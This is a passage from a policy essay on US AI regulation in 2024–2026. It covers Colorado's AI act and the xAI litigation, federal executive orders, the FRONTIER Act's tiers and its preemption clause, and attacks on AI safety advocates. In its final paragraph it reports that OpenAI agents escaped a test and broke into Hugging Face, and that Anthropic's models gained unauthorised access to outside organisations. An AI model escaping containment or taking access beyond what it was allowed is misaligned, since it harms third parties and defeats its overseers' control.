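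| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the act but states "reservations" about its effect on innovation |
| August 2025 | A special session delays the start to June 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Order 14365 criticises the act |
| March 2026 | Polis releases text for a replacement |
| April 9, 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sues |
| April 24, 2026 | The Justice Department joins the suit |
| April 27, 2026 | The court pauses enforcement, with both sides' agreement |
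| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the replacement, SB 26-189 |

xAI argued that the act violated free speech by pressing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department (2026) relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintended differences in results between groups, while the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. In its complaint, the department said that companies would adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability, even if no court had found anything unlawful.

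The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which runs to November 16, 2026, shows no ruling on these arguments. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act until 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The pause also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so it could delay enforcement of SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

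The new law is much less demanding. Businesses must tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and those people get some rights in response, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the old law's bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the changes may leave the court little of the original case to decide.

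Much of the pressure on Colorado to retreat came from the state's own Democrats rather than from the lawsuits. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) names five prominent Democrats, besides Polis, who had voiced concerns and successfully pressed for the 2025 delay. One was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who later had to defend the act in court. The complaint by xAI (2026) quotes him as calling the act "really problematic". Polis had also released his replacement text before xAI sued, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) shows.

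Federal action may have made Colorado's legislature move faster. No amending bill existed when xAI filed its complaint on April 9, and McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* says lawmakers eventually had less than two weeks to pass one. But the existing law's June 30 start date also gave them a reason to hurry. The Justice Department may have had its clearest influence on the diversity provision, which legislators removed within weeks of the department's complaint.

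The votes, which LawFuel gives as 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, also suggest broad dissatisfaction with the old law. Even the act's original sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Colorado would probably have weakened the act without either lawsuit, though perhaps later and with different details.

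### States that went ahead

Connecticut, like New York and Illinois, enacted an AI law after Order 14365. Governor Ned Lamont signed the broad bill, SB 5, in 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment".

Lamont, Hochul and Pritzker are all Democrats, so party may explain much of the contrast with Utah, though Utah is only one case. The order could also have deterred cautious legislators from introducing some bills without leaving any public record, and the three governors' signatures can't show whether it did.

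The administration has had less success in court against Minnesota. xAI sued over the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to create fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting the company in August 2026. This lets the government give the court its views without becoming a party.

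On July 31, the day before Minnesota's ban on AI nudification took effect, a federal court refused to block it. On September 4 the court also denied an injunction that would have lasted for the whole case, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), so the law stays in force while the suit continues. The Minnesota and Colorado cases don't settle whether a state may compel a developer to publish a safety framework, because a ban on fake nudes and a discrimination law raise different constitutional questions from a publication requirement.

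### The partial turn of 2026

The administration became more interested in checking frontier models after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models with major security implications would reach the public only after companies had "proven" them safe. Such an order would go further than any of the state laws, which do not require approval before release.

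The administration soon retreated from that position. An early draft would reportedly have asked developers to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the White House pulled a draft on May 21, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones.

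On June 2 Trump signed a milder version, Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It reduced the early access period to 30 days and left participation voluntary. It also explicitly ruled out licensing or compulsory approval before release, which Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described as more favourable to industry. But it kept the draft's main idea, including classified government review of the most capable models.

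The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's order. Biden required companies to report on their models, whereas Trump asked them to submit models for review. Officials can learn more by testing an unreleased model themselves than by reading a company's report. A voluntary scheme could therefore produce better information than Biden's rule, as long as the companies with the riskiest models take part.

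Several companies had already agreed to testing. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the federal AI Safety Institute, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies might join to show that they are responsible, or because they expect stricter rules if they refuse.

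They had some reason to expect that. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Congress had already given the executive this power, so the administration did not need a new law or the company's consent. The White House wanted to avoid imposing general duties on developers but was willing to restrict particular models that worried it.

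The evidence about cause is stronger here than in Colorado. Hassett linked the proposed review to models with security implications soon after Mythos showed what such a model could do. The signed order cut the draft's 90 days to 30, which fits Trump's reported concern about China. We know less about whether he reached that view himself or heard it from companies.

### New terms and a voluntary accord

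On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and outside audits of frontier models. The signing followed a White House summit with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

The accord is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it, whereas a company that broke Illinois's audit law could face a state penalty. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such promises may still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer for negligence, for example, could point out that its main rivals had agreed to outside audits. The accord also makes it harder for companies to object to audits in principle, though they can still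 argue about who should set the standard and who should punish failures to meet it.

Trump signed Order 14434 the same day. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. For now, the two terms have the same legal meaning, but the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. A narrower or broader definition could change which systems federal laws cover. As with Biden's threshold, a definition in an order could matter most if legislators adopt it.

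Responsibility for the lawsuits against states has also changed, though less conspicuously. Then-Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, within the deadline in Order 14365, according to LexBlog. On October 13 her successor, Todd Blanche, set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate the Justice Department's work against foreign actors, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force took over the AI Litigation Task Force's open cases and staff.

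The new task force also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI and advises on legislation. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's founding memo still calls for rules that support innovation "without burdensome regulation". The administration can therefore keep suing states, but the officials who would bring those suits now have other duties too.

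## Votes in Congress and the bargain over state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and since 2025 much of the technology industry has asked it to, because the laws differ from state to state. In exchange, the members of Congress who write frontier AI bills want large developers to accept federal duties to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and report incidents. The first proposal offered companies relief from state laws and required nothing in return.

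### The ten-year moratorium

The original version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 tax and spending bill, would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause, which Hung (2026) quotes, covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have applied to rules on hiring software along with frontier laws. This breadth helps explain the range of its opponents. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans as opponents.

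On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause from the budget bill, which President Trump signed three days later. The vote shows that a long freeze on state laws with no federal rules had too little support to survive, but the margin is weak evidence of what each senator thought of preemption. Some senators probably opposed any override of state law, while others may have wanted a shorter freeze or a federal standard to go with it. Once the clause was clearly going to lose, even a senator who liked it had little reason to defend it on the record and annoy officials at home.

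Preemption's supporters soon tried again. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". An attempt to attach preemption to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators often attach clauses to it that might not pass alone. Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws in December.

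Both failures came in a Republican-controlled Congress. The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not have blocked the moratorium without Republican help. Ordinary bills usually need 60 Senate votes, and therefore Democratic support. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI law. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Her explanation fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows, since Obernolte already had a proposal and Mythos gave her a reason to negotiate over it.

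### Three years of relief for three years of duties

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on June 4, 2026. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, and undergo an audit every six months. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, presented these duties as a way to "elevate" the leading state laws to national standards.

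In return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still have regulated how people used a model after its release. This would have left most state AI laws in force but blocked the frontier laws, which mainly concern what a developer does before release.

This would also have displaced laws already in force, though the press often called it a freeze. Trahan's office named California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of a law on watermarking AI content. The office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner was therefore probably wrong to report that the draft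 would leave the frontier laws alone.

The federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Both halves of the bargain were temporary, so a later Congress would have had to renegotiate it.

The 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress that June opposed the three-year freeze, as did several groups that wanted stronger AI rules. Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the "current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should "protect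 at least as much as it preempts". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any limit on states' power to protect workers.

Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release it, argued that a patchwork of fifty state laws would put the country behind China. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the text "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

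The draft was stricter than state law in some respects and looser in others. It required an audit every six months, which no state did, and California and New York required no audits at all. But its 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents matched California's and was much longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The opponents' better argument was that if a model showed a new danger in 2027, a state could not have responded with a rule on development until 2029 or later. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose own frontier bill had failed, told a panel in December 2026.

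### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. In July, the Science Committee approved the parts assigned to it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two other members of each party. The bill imposes greater duties on larger developers.

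| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
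| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Developers in the upper tiers also have the duties of the tiers below. The spending test covers start-ups that invest heavily but earn too little to meet the $500 million revenue tests in state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The government could therefore release developers from the rules without new legislation, but would need Congress to cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

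The verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines an acceptable level as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to make this comparison, and a developer with very optimistic forecasts could justify a lot of risk. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it has responded, or will respond, to any recommended fixes.

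Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still lets a developer make the first decision on whether to release a dangerous model. The government could step in afterwards, or before release if it knew of the danger. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days and, after a formal finding, for 90 days at a time. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

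These powers go well beyond a transparency rule, but they come with a protection for developers that has drawn less attention than preemption. The Secretary's order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. LawAI criticised the use of powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI and that gave the affected company no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a hearing within weeks and then go to court. These rights may matter almost as much to a company such as Anthropic as relief from state laws.

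### What Section 9(b) would displace

The industry's gain from the bargain is in Section 9(b), which would bar states from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, or incident reporting. The ban would not cover general laws or laws on the use of AI, the protection of children, or states' own purchases.

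The sponsors won some support by narrowing the preemption clause during seven weeks of consultation on the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the earlier clause, endorsed the bill, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The FRONTIER Act would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but its clause has no expiry date, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years. Keith mistakenly attributes the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act.

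The three areas in Section 9(b) are the ones where states already have frontier laws, which developers mostly tolerate. They do not include a ban on unreasonably risky releases, a shutdown duty or a new liability rule. The audit area does cover licences, because it includes any approval a state requires before training or release. Read literally, the bill would therefore stop Illinois from requiring an audit but might let it pass much of SB 1047. Developers would no doubt argue in court that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme, and they might win.

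State whistleblower protections probably survive for the same reason. The FRONTIER Act omits the June draft's chapter on whistleblowers, which the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the draft's best provision. Employees in California and Illinois could still rely on state law, but those in states without such a law would gain no protection.

The essay also warned that the preemption does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the duty to publish, perhaps on free-speech grounds, states would still be barred from imposing one of their own. One added sentence could fix this by making Section 9(b) lapse if the federal duties do.

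Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework, but Section 9(b) has no delayed start. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before any federal rules replaced them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

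### From ceiling to floor

In July both sponsors described the bill as a single standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan said it gave developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". On November 19, just over two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, she released an outline calling for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place.

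The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The election probably made the change easier. In June Trahan needed Republican votes to pass any bill in the House, and she had to accept preemption to get them. From January she won't need them there. But safety groups and unions had been pressing her for months, and she might have moved towards a floor even if Republicans had kept the House.

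A floor would remove most of what the industry was getting from the bargain, because developers would take on the federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law. The July version set a ceiling, yet CCIA, a technology trade group, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Developers might still accept a floor in return for the limits on emergency orders, or because a strong federal law would give states less reason to pass their own.

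### Illinois's audit under each version

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit closely resembles the one that Illinois will require from 2028 and differs mainly in which companies it covers. Illinois's audit applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal audit has a lower revenue threshold but also depends on how much a company spends on AI.

These three developers are invented, and each has trained a frontier model and does business in Illinois. The amounts are their yearly revenue and their AI spending over three years.

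| Developer | Illinois law alone | FRONTIER Act as introduced | FRONTIER Act with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $600 million revenue, $700 million spending | State audit | No audit | State audit |
| B: $60 million revenue, $2 billion spending | No audit | Federal audit | Federal audit |
| C: $20 billion revenue, $50 billion spending | State audit | Federal audit and a verifier | Federal audit and a verifier; perhaps the state audit too |

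Under a ceiling, nobody would check whether developer A kept its promises, because it spends too little to require the federal audit and Section 9(b) would prevent Illinois from enforcing its own. Developer B would be audited under either version, which Illinois law alone would not require. Even a ceiling would bring developer C, the largest, more scrutiny than Illinois law does, because the verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough.

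Illinois might object that Section 9(b) bars only "new" obligations and that its audit law dates from July 2026. The sponsors evidently meant to cover existing laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. But the summary is not part of the bill, and a court would start with the text.

Under a federal floor, it is difficult to decide which law protects people more. Illinois's auditor checks compliance with the state's disclosure rules as well as with the framework. The federal bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, which could soon exceed the Illinois maximum of $3 million. A court might displace the Illinois audit if it compared the two laws as a whole, but keep parts of both if it compared them clause by clause. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would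 decide. The full text of Trahan's revision might answer it but has not appeared.

Illinois could avoid some of the duplication itself, because it has the power to accept compliance with a comparable federal law. If state officials accepted compliance with the FRONTIER Act, developer C would face a single set of checks even if the federal law were only a floor.

### Demands beyond disclosure

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the same month as the FRONTIER Act. It would bring back the shutdown duty that disappeared from frontier bills after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

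The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model but would not require the developer to build the means to stop it. A suspension order would do little if the company could not find or control all its running copies. The act would, however, let the government intervene when a catastrophe is imminent. As Crowell & Moring describes it, the Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a system had caused an incident, when much of the harm might already be done. The two bills would therefore work better together, if Congress could agree on which department would be in charge.

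Other heavy duties from SB 1047 have also reappeared. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and Trahan has a similar one. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Wiener, who won a House seat in November, wants independently verified safety standards and fines for violations.

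Members of Congress can introduce bills with little effort, so this list is better evidence of what advocates and some legislators want than of what could pass. Disclosure and audits still have the broadest support. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already backed them.

### The position in December 2026

Congress is in its lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of new members in January. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. But in early December Trahan was still rewriting the bill, and negotiations over the year-end defence bill centred on exports of AI chips to China. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will probably have to reintroduce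 them.

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, enough to pass a bill on the floor without Obernolte. Their 56 senators would need four Republicans to end debate. Trump, who has repeatedly called for a single standard, could then veto the bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A federal frontier law in 2027 therefore almost certainly needs terms that Trump or a substantial number of Republicans will accept.

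Until Congress acts, state laws remain in force and legislatures can add to them. Supporters of a floor can accept that, but companies that want a single set of rules face more state laws the longer they wait. That gives the companies a reason to offer more than they did in June, perhaps stricter audits in exchange for a ceiling on a few narrow subjects. Fiefia's position would allow such a deal. He wants states to keep their authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, but would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

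## The political standing of AI safety advocates, 2023 to 2026

Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, according to From the New World, a newsletter by another opponent of the bill. In November 2026 he became a founding member of a House caucus on AI safety. He may have changed his mind about the risks, or he may just prefer federal rules to Californian ones, but either way he was willing to be associated with the label "AI safety".

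A group's political standing is how seriously people in power take it. Nobody can measure that directly, but four signs are visible from outside.

| Sign | What high standing looks like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials ask advocates for advice or hire people from their field | An official may listen and then ignore the advice |
| Sponsors | Legislators put their names to advocates' bills | Introducing a bill costs little |
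| Allies | Unions, businesses and members of both parties join in | Allies may want different things from the same bill |
| Replies | Opponents have to answer the argument, because attacking its source doesn't work | Opponents often do both |

A group can have high standing and be wrong, or be right and have none.

### Early access in 2023

AI safety advocates had a lot of access to policymakers in 2023, considering how young their field was. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests, and Congress held many hearings. At one in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation. Goldman (2024) writes in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that many people suspected his motives.

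Donors who worried about AI risk also paid to bring technical experts into government. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trained fellows and helped them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money. Many of the movement's members prioritise AI risk. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the initial grant at $2.9 million. The placements are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because fellows work for the offices that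 take them on and some specialised in biotechnology.

Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, wrote in Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that "doomers" led almost all the groups then working on AI policy, and that legislators turned to them because they "were the only ones who showed up". Ball is hostile to these groups, but his account would explain why their position weakened once investors and companies began to lobby in earnest. Congress, meanwhile, mostly gave up on AI legislation until after the 2024 election.

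### Attacks on the people behind SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the resistance to SB 1047. They gathered opposition letters signed by more than a hundred start-ups, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Wiener told Goldman that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, said he had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

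Some opponents attacked the bill's backers. When a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism appeared online, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Others accused Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. Hendrycks answered the accusation by giving up about $20 million in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill.

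Other critics objected to the bill's text. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, was among those who found it vague, and opponents said developers might be held responsible for what their customers did with a model. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agreed that developers should be more accountable. But he pointed out that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and he thought the bill was based on a misunderstanding of how they work. Better drafting could have met his objection, regardless of who had funded the campaign.

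The bill kept its majority in the legislature despite the personal attacks, and in his veto message Newsom criticised its scope and did not mention its donors. But two California Democrats in Congress who might have been the advocates' allies, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, publicly opposed the bill.

### Money from a few donors

The complaint about funding grew into a broader theory. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", blamed public distrust of AI on what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favoured strict rules or moratoriums. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced much of their money to a small circle, including Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

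The complaint has some merit. Open Philanthropy funded both Horizon and the Center for AI Safety, so when several groups give a legislator the same advice, their opinions may be less independent than she thinks. Donors can also decide which groups survive. But Wilson's classification suggests that some dependence on donors is hard to avoid, because few people will pay to lobby for a benefit they share with everyone else.

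Who pays an advocate's salary also has little bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were prominent AI researchers long before they supported SB 1047, and the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it too. A map of grants does not establish Sacks's claim that the groups had manufactured public distrust. He would have to show that their campaigns made people more worried than they would otherwise have been.

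### Help for the largest developers

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". On this view, large developers encourage fear of AI to get rules that start-ups can't afford to follow.

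Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The journalist Reed Albergotti, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), described the idea that safety talk was merely a commercial tactic as a convenient line for people who want faster AI development.

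The companies' behaviour in 2024 is the best evidence against the capture charge. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Meta criticised it, though large developers should have welcomed the bill if it favoured them. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* argued that they objected because the bill applied to them and not to start-ups. It added that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which claimed to be defending small firms, both owned stakes in OpenAI.

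The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss for Anthropic than for independent advocates, because the company advised on SB 1047 and supported SB 53 and the Illinois audit law. The two have also become harder to separate, since Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped fund Public First, the main election group for AI safety, according to NDTV Profit. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after he had left his post. A legislator who wants to guard against capture can check whether a bill's duties would also suit Anthropic's rivals and whether it exempts small firms.

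### Harms that had not happened

Opponents of SB 1047 also said it addressed speculative dangers and left real ones unregulated. Ng wanted a law against fake pornography made without the subject's consent. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, preferred rules on particular uses, such as cloning someone's voice to commit fraud. Some researchers who study present-day harms suspected that talk of extinction was crowding out action on bias and surveillance.

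Wiener replied that other California bills dealt with discrimination and deepfakes, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". This is a fair answer about the legislature's agenda, but it doesn't show that the larger danger is real. Advocates could not point to an AI catastrophe, and would never be able to if their preferred rules worked. They had to rely on test results and expert judgement, so it mattered a great deal whether legislators trusted them.

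Safety advocates also struggled because the public had different priorities. As late as September 2025, Transformer observed that most Americans worried about losing their jobs or about chatbots contributing to teenage suicides, while safety researchers worried about risks that were still theoretical.

### The retreat of 2025

By 2025 the word "safety" was out of favour with national governments. The third international AI summit, in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit, and India named the next one the AI Impact Summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS treats the new names as part of a wider move towards investment and adoption. In Washington, critics of AI safety advocates, such as Sacks and Ball, now held official posts.

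The policies changed less than the names. After its renaming, the American institute signed more agreements to test models before release, and Trump's AI Action Plan called for "constant vigilance" against new risks from AI. At the state level, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both kept the word "safety" in their full titles. California was more cautious. After SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, it named SB 53 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

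Advocates also came under legal pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a sponsor of SB 53 with three full-time employees. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its change from a nonprofit structure, and it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. The subpoena also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics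 to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext for intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that Encode's support for Musk raised "legitimate questions" about its funding. According to The Decoder, he also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it could fit with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them". The Decoder also reported that Calvin thought OpenAI found it hard to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this".

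OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. It is less clear why the company needed Calvin's messages about a state bill on safety plans. Encode said it had no funding from Musk and refused to hand over documents, and by October it had heard nothing more. The recipients had to find lawyers and time, both scarce in an organisation of three people, though none of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

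The attack also drew criticism from within OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company to engage with critics more constructively. SB 53 still became law. Calvin went public only after Newsom signed it, because he didn't want the story to be "Encode and OpenAI fighting" instead of the bill's merits.

### Incidents and insiders in 2026

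Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Mythos model made it harder to dismiss AI risks as distant. Even officials with little interest in safety groups, including some at the White House, could see that a model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities was a security problem. People who believed the accusations of regulatory capture could still suspect Anthropic of exaggerating, since the company itself had announced the danger.

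That suspicion became harder to sustain in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from the episode. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

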